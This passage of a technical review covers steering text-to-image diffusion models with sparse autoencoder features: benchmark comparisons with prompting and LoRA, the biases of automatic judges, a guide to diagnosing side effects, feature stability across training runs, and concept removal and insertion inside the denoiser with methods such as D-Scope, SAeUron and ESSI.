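### The dispute over language models

The most thorough comparison with simple baselines concerns text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering on 500 concepts in two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A judge model rated the concept, the relevance to the instruction and the fluency, each from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

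3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. For each concept and method, the researchers chose the best steering strength using five instructions and tested it on five others.

Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, and training a low-rank adapter (LoRA) scored 0.615. Steering with a difference of means scored 0.239, and steering with SAE features scored 0.165. The difference of means was computed from 144 example texts per concept, half with the concept and half without.

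Wu, Arora and colleagues also used those texts to choose the SAE feature that best detected each concept. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. They attribute the poor results partly to the automatic labels, which often describe particular words instead of broader ideas. The benchmark's concepts came from those labels, so if a label was wrong, the SAE had to produce a concept that its feature didn't represent, while the other methods could learn the concept from examples.

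In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that people had given their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they computed the share of each post's tokens on which the feature was active, and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They kept only tags with enough examples and only features with at least a small effect on the output, then used the 50 best feature-label pairs from each forum.

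With these pairs, SAE steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums but remained below prompting. The change in labels and features seems to explain most of the improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their original labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench. The features their method selected steered better than random ones even with the original labels, so both selecting and relabelling features helped.

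Other possible explanations are weaker. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu, Arora and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept. In Jørgensen and Hansen's own tests, sparser SAEs made little difference, and filtering features by their effect on the output didn't add much either, although a similar filter had clearly helped Arad and colleagues.

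The two results are compatible. AxBench measured how well SAE features work when a user relies on a large list of automatic labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen measured the best features they could find, out of about 131,000 in each SAE. Their comparison with LoRA is indirect, because they took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of running LoRA on the new labels. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, which suggests that the new concepts were easier, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The method also did not work well on a second language model, Llama 3.1 8B.

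Both tests mostly steer with one feature per concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining similar features improves steering in language models, so single-feature tests may understate what an SAE can do.

Neither side tested an image model, but accurate labels probably matter there too, because a wrong label makes a working feature look useless in any model. A study of image steering should therefore report how many features it tried and how it chose the ones it shows. Tagged captions could replace the Stack Exchange posts, but a text encoder doesn't predict the next word, so checking a feature's effect would require generating images.

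The difference of means' lead over SAE features has parallels in images, both in the *D-Scope* results and in Ekin and Gandelsman's comparison with SAEdit. Prompting's large lead applies less well to images, because AxBench doesn't penalize a steered answer for differing from the unsteered one, as long as it is relevant and fluent. Someone who wants to make a chef look older without otherwise changing the chef or the kitchen cares a great deal about such differences.

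### Automatic judges

Using CLIP to judge edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4's images is awkward, because the model's text encoder also comes from a CLIP model. If that encoder represents "elderly" and "grey-haired" too similarly, an edit meant to age a face may produce grey hair on a young one, and a judge with the same encoder may score it as a success. The overlap is partial, because the judge also uses CLIP's image encoder, which plays no part in generating the picture. Olson and colleagues don't specify which CLIP model they used as the judge. A separately trained judge with a different text encoder would be less likely to share the error.

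Olson and colleagues did at least check Qwen2.5-VL's labels with a different model. The All-in-One Slider tests used Qwen2.5-VL to score edits, so another study could easily use it for both labelling and scoring. If the model tends to describe any vivid picture as "creative expression", it will give many features that label and then confirm it when scoring. A second model from the same family may have the same tendency. High agreement would then show that the scoring is consistent, but the labels could still be wrong.

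The *D-Scope* benchmark uses SigLIP 2 to select the feature for a description, choose the best steering strength, and score the final image. An error in how SigLIP 2 matches "wooden table" to pictures could therefore affect all three steps in the same direction. Using a different model for the final score would separate the evaluation from the selection.

A judge may also fail on images unlike those it was trained on. For its style experiment, *D-Scope* first tried an existing classifier of artistic styles, but that classifier was right only about 10% of the time on images from the paper's two generators, so almost any edit would have appeared to remove the style. *D-Scope* then trained a new classifier for each generator, reaching 77.5% and 66.7% accuracy, and kept only the ten styles that both recognized reliably. Even the new classifiers sometimes labelled an image as a different style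 when brushwork or mosaic tiles were still visible.

Judges can also be too strict. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that the AxBench judge scored zero for the concept, although it was arguably present. One feature labelled "spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and a "cavalry" feature turned an ambiguous sentence about a chicken into one about a horse. In a small trial, Danish students tended to give some ratings higher than the judge model did, but the trial found no clear bias towards any steering method.

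People can measure a judge's errors by checking a random sample of its decisions, including some on unsteered images. Suppose that the judge detects 90% of real changes but also reports a change in 15% of pairs that have none. If it reports success for 45% of steered images, the corrected success rate is

(0.45 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 40%

The judge's error rates have to be measured on images like the ones in the test. A judge that works well on photographs of faces may need to be checked again on cartoons, and strong steering can produce images unlike any of those used to measure the error rates.

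## Side effects and failures, and how to diagnose them

An edit can go wrong in the SAE, the text encoder or the denoiser, and the resulting pictures may look alike. Finding the cause usually means repeating the edit with one of these parts left out. The easiest check is to generate the picture at λ = 0. If it already differs from the original, the reconstruction error is the cause. This can happen with methods that replace the embedding.

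### Another attribute changes too

When Kamenetsky and colleagues used SAEdit to give a woman a beard, the woman turned into a man. When they made a dog green, it came out looking like a cartoon. They suggest that the SAE cannot fully separate concepts that the image model entangles, but they don't test this.

Their explanation combines two possible causes that need different remedies. The denoiser's training data may have included so few bearded women that the denoiser draws a man whenever it draws a beard. Alternatively, the denoiser may be able to draw a bearded woman, but the SAE's "beard" direction also encodes maleness, perhaps because beards and men nearly always occur together in the SAE's training texts.

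Typing the attribute into the prompt helps to tell these causes apart. You can generate 40 images of "a woman with a beard" without the SAE, then use the same starting noises to generate "a woman" with the beard edit, and count the men in each set. If both sets contain about 30 men, the association exists without the SAE, and a better SAE is unlikely to remove it. If the typed prompt produces 3 men and the edit produces 30, the image model can draw a bearded woman and the edit is the cause.

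If a direction for adding a beard also makes the person look male, it can sometimes be repaired by running phrases such as "a man" and "her father" through the SAE, removing the direction's features that activate on them, and repeating the edit. Writing the prompt pairs about women as well as men may also help. If the SAE's only beard feature also represents men, the SAE needs training texts that separate the two. If the image model itself associates beards with men, a second edit towards "woman" may counteract this, but could also weaken the beard.

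Another possible cause of the green dog is where the edit was applied. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) studied what each token contributes by keeping its vector and replacing all the others with padding-token vectors, so that the denoiser draws what that one token represents. They found that the vector for "dog" in "a green dog" contained no visual information about green. SAEdit adds green to the "dog" vector, so the denoiser receives a combination that ordinary prompts seldom produce. One could test this by starting from "a plain dog" and applying the edit to "plain" instead. If typing "a green dog" and editing "plain" both give a natural-looking animal, the position of the edit was the problem.

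### The object or person drifts as the strength rises

When Kim and Ghadiyaram steered the prompt "tree with bench" towards "winter" in SDXL-Turbo, the style of the bench changed along with the season. They note that higher steering strengths sometimes alter objects and people in this way. The problem is milder in SAEdit, where, in one example, making a woman angry also slightly changed her hair colour, necklace and the texture of her dress.

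Concept Steerers adds its edit at every position in the prompt, so it also changes the vector for "bench". If leaving that position unedited preserves the bench's style, the edit to that word caused the change in style.

If the bench still changes, the edit may be too large. A useful measure is its length relative to the vector it changes, ‖λw‖/‖x‖. When this ratio is high, the result may be unlike any embedding used to train the denoiser. As a control, a random vector of the same length can be added instead. If it alters the bench as much as "winter" does, the edit's size is a more likely cause than its meaning.

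One remedy for side effects is to use the weakest steering strength that works. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) finds this strength without generating images during the search, using SAEs inside SDXL's denoiser. It trains a linear classifier to distinguish activations that contain a concept from those that don't. To add the concept, it chooses the smallest strength at which the classifier detects the concept in at least 95% of the edited image patches.

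The same idea should work on text embeddings. Suppose that a classifier gives a token's vector the score u·x + c, and that a positive score means "winter". Adding λw raises the score by λ(u·w), so if u·w is positive, the vector crosses the boundary at

λ = −(u·x + c) / (u·w)

A vector with a score of −3 and u·w = 2 needs λ = 1.5. The 95th percentile of this value over many vectors gives a starting strength. The classifier's only input is the embedding, and the denoiser may not produce any snow until λ is larger. Baker also measures the final results on generated images, because later parts of the denoiser can undo an edit.

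Changing when the edit is applied can also help. In the example of the angry woman, SAEdit's gradual schedule restored the hair, necklace and dress while keeping the expression. This doesn't work when SDXL-Turbo generates an image in a single step, because there is no later step at which to apply the edit.

Kim and Ghadiyaram propose letting users select the region to change. Mun, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing*, use one way of doing this. At each step, they combine the original and edited image arrays with a mask m, which is 1 in the background and 0 in the region to edit:

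z = m z_original + (1 − m) z_edited

Limiting the edit to the tree with a mask would leave the bench unchanged, but it would also keep snow off the rest of the scene. Masks therefore suit changes to an object better than changes of season.

### Nothing happens, or the change makes no sense

Attempts to steer Stable Diffusion 3.5 have given contradictory results. Olson and colleagues had difficulty and attributed it to the model's three text encoders, yet Kamenetsky and colleagues edited its images through T5 alone. Both papers show only example images for this model, and their set-ups differ in several ways.

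| | Olson and colleagues | Kamenetsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SAE input | Full output of two CLIP encoders and T5 | T5 output, without padding |
| Choice of features | Highly active ones | Those that differ between paired prompts |
| Edit | One feature at a time | A direction built from 100 prompt pairs |
| Outcome | Many features had no clear meaning | Visible, gradual edits |

The T5 directions worked even with three encoders, so the number of encoders cannot be the whole explanation. Kamenetsky and colleagues do not say what they did with the CLIP encoders. If they left those encoders unedited, the T5 edit was strong enough to overcome their influence.

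Mixing the encoders' outputs in one SAE is a more likely cause. The two CLIP vectors at each position have 2,048 numbers in total, and the model pads them with zeros to T5's length of 4,096, so half of every CLIP row is zero. If Olson and colleagues added a feature's direction at every position, a feature learned from T5 would have put non-zero numbers into that half of the CLIP rows, where the denoiser was trained only on zeros.

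The way features are chosen may matter as much as the mixed training data. An SAE trained on both CLIP and T5 vectors can reduce its error by using some features only to mark which encoder a vector came from. These features would be highly active but have no visible meaning. Choosing features by comparing pairs of prompts avoids them, because they are equally active in both prompts. To separate the effect of feature choice from that of mixed training data, one could use prompt pairs to choose features from the combined SAE, and choose highly active features from an SAE trained on T5 alone.

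Before training an SAE for a model with several text encoders, it helps to find out which encoder controls the attribute. You can test this by encoding "a chef" and "an elderly chef", then giving the denoiser the T5 vectors from the second prompt and everything else from the first. If the chef looks older, an SAE trained on T5 has a good chance of working. If the chef looks older only when the CLIP vectors come from the second prompt and everything else from the first, CLIP is the better encoder to train it on.

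Sometimes the denoiser can't draw what the embedding describes. In Flux, Kaplan and colleagues found that 11% of the words and fixed phrases they tested had no token that produced the right image on its own. In 88% of these cases, using all of the item's tokens together also failed. To check whether T5's vectors captured the item's meaning, they inserted them into the instruction "describe" and generated an answer with T5's decoder, which image models don't use. The description was accurate in 67% of the cases. For "tuba", the decoder described a musical instrument played by blowing into the mouthpiece, although the image model failed to draw one.

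One could run the same check on a steered vector. If T5's description includes the new attribute but the picture does not, the denoiser is the likely cause, and a better SAE won't help. If the description lacks the attribute, the edit is probably too weak or points in the wrong direction. But a garbled description may only mean that T5's decoder cannot handle an artificial vector.

### The edit reaches another subject, or a removed concept survives

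Kaplan and colleagues found that in Flux, which uses T5, a word's meaning usually sits in just one or two of its tokens, which suggests that edits don't usually leak because the meaning is spread over many tokens. The word "pelican" becomes "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produces a pelican. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", "Gate" alone produces the bridge. Among items with two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens did not produce the item. Removing such tokens reduced the share of images that failed to match their prompts from 16.5% to 13%.

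An edit can therefore fail because it targets the wrong token. Changing the token "pe" may do nothing, and removing a landmark from "Golden" and "Bridge" may leave it intact in "Gate". Generating an image from each token on its own shows which tokens matter. Kaplan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict this from the token vectors with 83% accuracy, so the check doesn't always require images. In CLIP and in Gemma, the language model SANA uses as its text encoder, the last token of an item usually carries its meaning.

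Meaning sometimes passes between items in the same prompt. Kaplan and colleagues tested 15,950 pairs of such items and found that one affected the other's vector in 10.65% of cases. Some of this is desirable, as when "old" affects "man". After excluding pairs that belong together, they estimated unintended leakage at 6.5%. For example, in "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" represented a pool table.

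On 110 prompts selected because they caused images to show the wrong meaning of a phrase, the faster version of Flux made this mistake in 94% of images. Encoding the affected phrase on its own and putting its vector back into the prompt reduced this to 14%. When only one of two people is being steered, the same replacement could clean up the other person's vector before the edit.

SAEdit changes one vector after T5 has finished, so the encoder cannot spread the edit to other words. If an edit to "woman" in "a woman and a boy on a beach" is meant to make her laugh but makes the boy laugh too, the denoiser has applied the attribute to both people, and the remedy is a mask or a lower edit strength. If a method edits an earlier layer of the encoder, comparing the final vector for "boy" before and after the edit shows whether the encoder spread it. CLIP passes information only from earlier words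 to later ones, so writing "a boy and a woman" would protect the vector for "boy" from an edit to "woman".

Kaplan and colleagues repeated their tests on SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP, and found that for 55% of items, no token could produce the item on its own. But the end-of-sentence token contained most of the prompt. Images generated from it alone matched the prompt 62% of the time, compared with 73% for the full prompt. An edit to one word may therefore have little effect in a CLIP-based model, and a concept removed from its word can survive in the end-of-sentence token. One way to check for this is to replace the word's vector with padding. If the concept still appears, other positions carry it.

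Mun and colleagues show that the end token can also cause one object to take on traits of another. CLIP fills the unused positions with copies of the end token, and the vector at each of these positions combines information from the whole prompt. With the prompt "a red diamond and a golden apple", diamond-like decorations appeared on the apple even after the researchers restricted each object's words to its own region. Replacing the end vectors with zeros, or with those of an empty prompt, badly damaged the picture.

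One solution encodes "a red diamond" and "a golden apple" separately, so that each has its own end tokens, and uses masks to match each encoding to its region. This reportedly leads to much less leakage, though it was tested without an SAE. A steering edit could be added to just one encoding. To remove a concept, it is simpler to edit every token position, but this affects everything else in the prompt. If the concept still appears, the method may have left unedited the features that the concept shares with others.

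### Retraining the SAE changes the results

Training the same SAE twice can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights, and matched each feature in one SAE with its closest counterpart in another. They counted a feature as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the same counterpart. By this measure, two SAEs shared 42% of their features in the small language model Pythia 160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B.

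Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to definite articles and similar words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91 for predicting when the feature would activate. Its closest counterpart in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Retraining an SAE could therefore lose a well-labelled feature. About 35% of the features in any one of nine SAEs still appeared in none of the other eight.

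More features, or more active features per token, reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the number of active features had an even sharper effect. About 64% of features were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. SAEdit's SAE has 300 active features, so it is an obvious candidate for this test. The result doesn't necessarily apply to it, because T5's vectors are long and features may stay stable with more of them active.

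No one seems to have published a measurement of how stable SAEs are between training runs on the text encoder of an image model. The nearest evidence is from the image encoder DINOv2, for which *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports a stability of about 0.5 for TopK SAEs over four runs, on a scale based on cosine similarity. The paper interprets this as roughly half the concepts surviving, but an average of 0.5 could also mean that most features changed partly. *Archetypal SAE* also proposes constraining the decoder to make SAEs more stable. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that the apparent gain came from giving every run the same initial decoder, and that the constraint had no advantage without this.

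Unstable features may matter less for steering than one would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable ones activated less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Switching off unstable features did less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than switching off a quarter as many stable ones.

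Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same region of the vector space in every run. A direction that combines several features, as in SAEdit or Concept Steerers, may therefore survive retraining better than a single labelled feature. This is easy to test by building the "elderly" direction from two SAEs and editing the same chef from the same starting noise. The pictures are worth comparing even when the features match, because if two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7, only about half of each one's squared length lies along the other.

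The simplest way to protect a steering tool from changes when the SAE is retrained is to save each decoder direction with its label. The saved vector will keep working as long as the text encoder stays the same and the method adds the vector to the original embedding. Anyone who needs a stable set of labels can train several SAEs and keep the features that reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from such features, and after brief further training these reconstructed vectors almost as accurately as the original SAEs. Training several SAEs is practical for text encoders, since Tian and colleagues trained theirs in under an hour.

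A larger SAE can replace one general feature with several specific ones (feature splitting). An "elderly" feature might become "elderly man", "elderly woman" and "old building", and raising just one could change a person's sex as well as their age. Adding the related directions together, or using a smaller SAE, may restore the general attribute.

In feature absorption, a general feature stops activating on some of its own examples because a more specific feature now encodes the general concept there. Suppose that "elderly" and "grandmother" have perpendicular unit directions f₁ and f₂, and that the word "grandmother" has the vector f₁ + f₂. Two separate features would reconstruct it with activations of 1 each, for a total of 2. But if the grandmother feature has the direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2, it can reconstruct the same vector alone with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. *A is for Absorption*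 (2024) proves that this kind of change lowers the sparsity penalty while keeping the reconstruction perfect. Under TopK, it also lets another feature activate.

Absorption is mainly a problem for removal. Raising the "elderly" feature can still make a chef look older, but setting it to zero does nothing to "grandmother", where it was already inactive. Running a list of words that imply the attribute through the SAE shows which ones leave the feature at zero. Subtracting a fixed amount of the feature's direction avoids the problem. None of the text-encoder studies discussed here measured splitting or absorption, so it is unclear how often either affects image steering.

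### Symptoms, checks and remedies

| What the user sees | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture changes at λ = 0 | Reconstruction error | Use the original embedding | Add the edit to the original vector |
| A beard turns a woman into a man, even when typed | Association in the image model | Count men in typed and steered images | Add an edit towards "woman", or change the image generator |
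| A beard turns a woman into a man only when steered | Male features in the direction | Look for features that activate on "a man" | Drop those features or rewrite the prompt pairs |
| A green dog looks like a cartoon | Possibly, an edit to the noun instead of an adjective | Edit "plain" in "a plain dog" | Edit the adjective |
| A bench changes with the season | An edit to its word, or too large an edit | Leave "bench" unedited; try a random direction | Lower the strength, start later or use a mask |
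| Nothing happens | Wrong encoder or token, or a denoiser that can't draw the attribute | Swap encoders, test single tokens, let T5 describe the vector | Edit the encoder and token that carry the attribute, or change the image generator |
| Features have no clear meaning | Mixed encoders, or features chosen only for high activation | Choose features with prompt pairs | Train one SAE per encoder |
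| A second person changes too | Spread through the encoder or denoiser | Compare that person's vector before and after | Encode the people separately, or use a mask |
| A removed concept survives | Meaning in another token, often CLIP's end token | Replace the concept's word with padding | Edit the tokens that carry it |
| Removal misses certain words | Feature absorption | Test a list of related words | Subtract a fixed amount |
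| A labelled feature disappears after retraining | A different random seed | Match decoder directions between runs | Save the direction, or keep features that reappear |

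## When to edit the image generator instead

When prompted for "a professor sloth wearing a tuxedo at a BBQ party", the image model SDXL Turbo added tents and strings of lights that weren't in the prompt. Surkov and colleagues removed each of them by turning down one feature of an SAE inside the denoiser. An SAE on the text encoder probably has no active feature for the lights, because no word in the prompt refers to them. A user could add "string lights" to the negative prompt, but only after seeing the picture and working out what to call the unwanted object.

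The text embedding also has no image coordinates. An edit to "wall" applies wherever a wall appears in the image, so changing only the wall's left half requires intervening in the denoising, for example with a mask. Inside the denoiser, each vector belongs to a position on a grid, so an edit can be limited to certain positions.

Timing is a smaller difference between editing the text encoder and editing the image generator. A text-side method can switch embeddings between steps, as SAEdit does, and Surkov and colleagues cite work that gives different layers of the denoiser different embeddings. But the text encoder gets no input from the partly generated image, so its output can't show when an object takes shape, or whether it appears at all.

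Features inside the denoiser can show what the image contains. *D-Scope* used labelled images to find one feature in SANA-Sprint that responds to nudity, then tested it on 118 images of other scenes. In 98% of random pairs of one nude and one non-nude image, the feature was more active on the nude image. The test was small and included no adversarial prompts, but such a detector measures the picture itself, so misleading wording alone would not get past it.

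### Painting features into a picture

SDXL Turbo is a version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps. Its U-Net has 11 blocks of layers that take in the text through cross-attention. Surkov and colleagues switched off each block in turn and chose the four that affected images most. For each of the four, they trained an SAE on the change the block makes to the vector at each position of a 16 × 16 grid. Images for 1.5 million captions gave 384 million training vectors per block. The best SAEs had 5,120 features, with 160 active at a time.

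To paint a feature into a picture, the user draws a mask and chooses a strength. Write u_p for the block's change at position p, and let m_p be 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. The edit is

u′_p = u_p + λ m_p w_f

where w_f is the feature's decoder direction. In one example, a feature for tiger texture covers a whole cat except its ears.

How well an edit stays within the areas where a feature is active depends on the block. When Surkov and colleagues strongly reduced features in the block that mainly controls colour and texture, pixels in those areas changed 4.7 times as much as pixels elsewhere. For the block that controls overall composition, the ratio was only 1.3. (The paper's table labels the two areas the other way round, but its text supports this reading.) A third block adds local details, and the role of the fourth remains unclear.

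The SAEs learned from one-step images, but their features also worked in four-step SDXL Turbo and in the original SDXL with 25 steps. SDXL Turbo is distilled from SDXL, so this does not suggest that the features would work in an unrelated model. A separate SAE for Flux Schnell, with 12,288 features and 20 active at a time, gave similar results in Flux Dev, a slower related model. The evidence for Flux consists of example images.

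Shabalin and colleagues studied Flux's denoiser more systematically, comparing dictionary-learning methods, sparsity levels and ways of preparing the activations. They found, as *D-Scope* notes, that an SAE can reconstruct Flux's activations accurately while many of the SAE's features stay inactive.

To measure steering, Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark of 296 prompt pairs, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with a pig. They generated both images from the same noise and moved the pig's most distinctive features into the bunny's image. For the same amount of change to the picture, SAE features matched the new prompt better than individual neurons or raw activations did in eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was object deletion, where the deleted object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. The benchmark assumes that the user has already generated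 a picture containing the desired feature.

Automatic labelling worked only for the composition block, where GPT-4o captioned each feature from images that activated it. Its captions for the other blocks were unsatisfactory because those features have subtler effects. To check the composition block's captions, Surkov and colleagues gave the model an empty prompt and switched on one feature at a time. The CLIP similarity between caption and generated image was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for the images that activated the feature most and 0.12 for random images. So in this block, labels based on what activates a feature also describe what it produces fairly well.

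### When each part of the picture forms

*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) trains separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.4. It labels features without a language model. An object detector and a segmentation model outline the objects in generated images, and a feature gets an object's name if its activation overlaps enough with the outline.

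They used these labels to predict a picture's layout. To locate a palm tree, for example, they looked for grid positions whose most active features had labels close in meaning to "palm tree". This gave a rough map of the final scene before the first denoising step was complete, when the denoiser's estimate of the picture still showed nothing recognizable.

Tinaz and colleagues then tried to change what they had predicted, for instance by forcing all the apples into the bottom-right quarter of the picture. Early edits could control the composition. Edits midway through the run could change the style but not the composition, and edits near the end could change only fine texture. Moving or removing a large object therefore requires an early edit. These results also fit SAEdit's practice of increasing the edit strength gradually to preserve a portrait's layout.

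Their text describes setting the apple features to zero outside the chosen quarter, but their formula subtracts a fixed multiple of each feature's direction, regardless of the feature's activation. Where there was no apple already, this pushes the vector past zero.

Having separate SAEs for each moment makes it hard to follow one feature over time. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (ReSAE) instead trains one SAE on the whole sequence of activations at six moments. Much of each activation is predictable from the previous one, so the method first subtracts that part:

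r_i = a_i − (W_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

Here a_i is the activation at moment i, and W_i and b_i come from a linear regression. If grass appears at the third moment and stays, the raw activations contain it from then on, but the remainders r_i should contain it only at the third moment.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 64% of the features had at least three fifths of their new activity in a single interval, compared with 4% for an SAE trained on the raw sequences. The researchers also switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known moments. Using the five features that changed most, they identified the right moment in 60% of 1,160 cases, compared with 25% for the SAE trained on raw sequences, which is no better than guessing.

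The method reconstructs activations less accurately than the raw SAE, capturing 47% of their variation compared with 58%. It also steers no better than other SAE designs, so it is mainly useful for showing when a feature enters the image, and therefore when to edit it.

### D-Scope: finding features through pictures

A user who wants a red dress still has to find the right feature among thousands. *D-Scope* does this without writing labels:

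1. Generate 10,000 images. For each feature, save the image patches that activate it most, one from each of 64 images. Skip features that are active in fewer than 64 images.
2. Turn the patches into vectors with SigLIP 2, and average them for each feature, giving more weight to patches with higher activations.
3. Turn the user's query into a vector with SigLIP 2's text encoder, and choose the feature whose average patch vector is most similar.
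4. Outline the dress in the unedited picture, then generate the picture again from the same noise, adding the feature's decoder direction inside the outline at every step.

A query for "red dress" may retrieve a feature for dresses instead of one for red. D-Scope can therefore subtract the vector for a plainer phrase:

q = t("red dress") − t("dress")

where t gives the normalized text vector. If the prompt already specifies a green dress, the phrase to subtract is "green dress".

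The researchers tested this on 15 SAEs in each of three settings. Subtracting the plainer phrase increased the average match to the query in all 45 comparisons. The average gain was 40% larger in SANA-Sprint, 11% larger in Nitro-1-PixArt and 44% larger in the slower model that SANA-Sprint was distilled from. But the rest of the picture changed less in only 22 of the 45 comparisons, probably because the search relies on what activates a feature, which is an imperfect guide to what the feature changes.

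Colours and patterns were relatively easy to change, but changes of shape or state, such as opening an umbrella, were harder to make with a single feature. With one SAE, moving features to the slower SANA model increased the change outside the object from 0.157 to 0.235 and reduced the improvement in the match from 0.032 to 0.029.

The search can find only features that are active often enough, and an accurate SAE may have very few of them. One SAE in an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt rebuilt 99.97% of the variation in its input, but only 1.5% of its features had been active in the last 256,000 training vectors. Of 184 sampled features, only one was active in enough images for the search to use.

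Initializing the SAE's offset at the average or geometric median of the training vectors increased the share of active features. It also improved steering in 22 of 24 comparisons for SAEs that use an L1 penalty or JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each feature. It brought no consistent improvement for TopK SAEs, which already had over 10,000 searchable features.

### From SAeUron to ESSI

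SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja's method for removing concepts, uses a single SAE for all denoising steps. It starts from a set of images that contain the concept and looks for features that account for a larger share of the activation there than in other images. As Baker describes it, the score of feature i for concept c is

s_i = μ_i(c) / Σ_j μ_j(c) − μ_i(other) / Σ_j μ_j(other)

where μ_i is the feature's average activation. If a feature accounts for 8% of the activation in pictures of horses and 1% in other pictures, its score is 0.07. A feature that accounts for 10% in both scores zero, however active it is.

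SAeUron multiplies the activations of the top features by a negative number wherever they are higher than usual. It chooses the multiplier and how many features to use by trial. Baker's version tries 56 combinations on 980 prompts each, which requires almost 55,000 images per concept.

ESSI, Baker's own method, replaces most of this search with linear classifiers. It first ranks features by the same score, computed only inside an outline of the object so that the background doesn't affect the ranking. It then uses a classifier to separate patches inside the outline from patches outside it, based on only the top k features. ESSI keeps the smallest k, up to 64, that reaches 95% of the accuracy obtained with all the features.

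To remove an object, ESSI uses the weakest edit after which a second classifier detects the object in at most 5% of its patches. To insert an object, it adds the directions of the same features inside the outline of whatever the picture already shows, and it chooses the strength in a similar way.

Baker tested both methods on 20 kinds of object in SDXL Turbo, using the SAEs of Surkov and colleagues. "Target removed" is the share of pictures in which an image classifier no longer recognized the object.

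| Method | How it sets the strength | Target removed | Other objects still recognized | Operations per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | Classifier | 67.6% | 99.0% | 28 trillion |
| ESSI | Generating test images | 82.7% | 99.5% | 31 quadrillion |
| SAeUron | Classifier, after its usual search for features | 72.2% | 97.8% | 250 quadrillion |
| SAeUron | Generating test images | 93.7% | 98.3% | 250 quadrillion |

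SAeUron removes objects best. ESSI needs about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron, but only eight times less for its better removal result, which requires generating test images. Two older ways of selecting features with classifiers did almost as well as ESSI at the automatically chosen strength. The reduction in computation therefore comes from using classifiers in general, and ESSI's ranking of features adds little until the strength is tuned.

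The averages hide ESSI's near-total failure to remove people. It succeeded in only about one picture in 50 with either way of setting the strength, while SAeUron succeeded in about three quarters when tuned on images. SDXL Turbo's SAE evidently has features that control whether people appear, but ESSI didn't select enough of them. Removing a person may take more features than the minimum needed to detect one.

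ESSI removed hardly any birds at the automatic strength but nearly all of them at the tuned strength. Even after an edit passes the classifier's test, later blocks can undo it, and so can the prompt, which still includes a bird.

For insertion, Baker divides the average change in the classifier's score for the new object by the average change for the other 19 objects. ESSI has the highest ratio, 2.64, when it reuses the tuned removal strength, and SAeUron's best is 2.59. When ESSI sets the strength fully automatically, its ratio drops to 1.99. For six of the 20 objects it is below 1, which means the edit changed the other objects' scores more, on average, than the intended object's.

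The ratio is also a weak test of insertion because it doesn't measure the direction of each change. An edit that made a picture look less like a horse could score as well as one that added a horse. The share of pictures in which the classifier recognizes the new object would be easier to interpret.

### Choosing where to edit

No experiment discussed here compares a text-encoder SAE with a denoiser SAE on the same task. The closest ones compare SAEdit with denoiser methods that use no SAE, and D-Scope's features with a reworded prompt. A direct test should be possible in SDXL Turbo, for which Kim and Ghadiyaram trained a text-encoder SAE and Surkov and colleagues trained denoiser SAEs. It could use the same prompts and noise for both, and measure how strongly each makes the intended change when both alter the rest of the picture by the same amount.

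An SAE adds little computation per image, whether it is applied to the text encoder or the image generator. Encoding one block's 256 vectors in SDXL Turbo takes about 3.4 billion operations, while Baker's totals imply about 4.5 trillion for generating and classifying one picture. Outlining automatically takes more computation, because the user first has to generate the unedited picture.

The difference in the resources needed for training is larger. A text-encoder SAE needs only texts, whereas collecting activations for a denoiser SAE requires generating images. The vectors Surkov and colleagues collected would take up about a terabyte per denoiser block at two bytes per number.

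The text encoder is the better place to start when the attribute belongs to a word in the prompt, or when several image models share the encoder. Editing the denoiser makes more sense for changing one part of a picture, for objects that the prompt doesn't mention, and for concepts that still appear after the text encoder is edited. If the image model can't draw the attribute, neither approach helps, and the model has to be retrained or replaced.

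| | Editing the text embedding | Editing inside the denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Words or the whole prompt; timing only by switching embeddings | Chosen regions, blocks and steps, including objects that the prompt doesn't mention |
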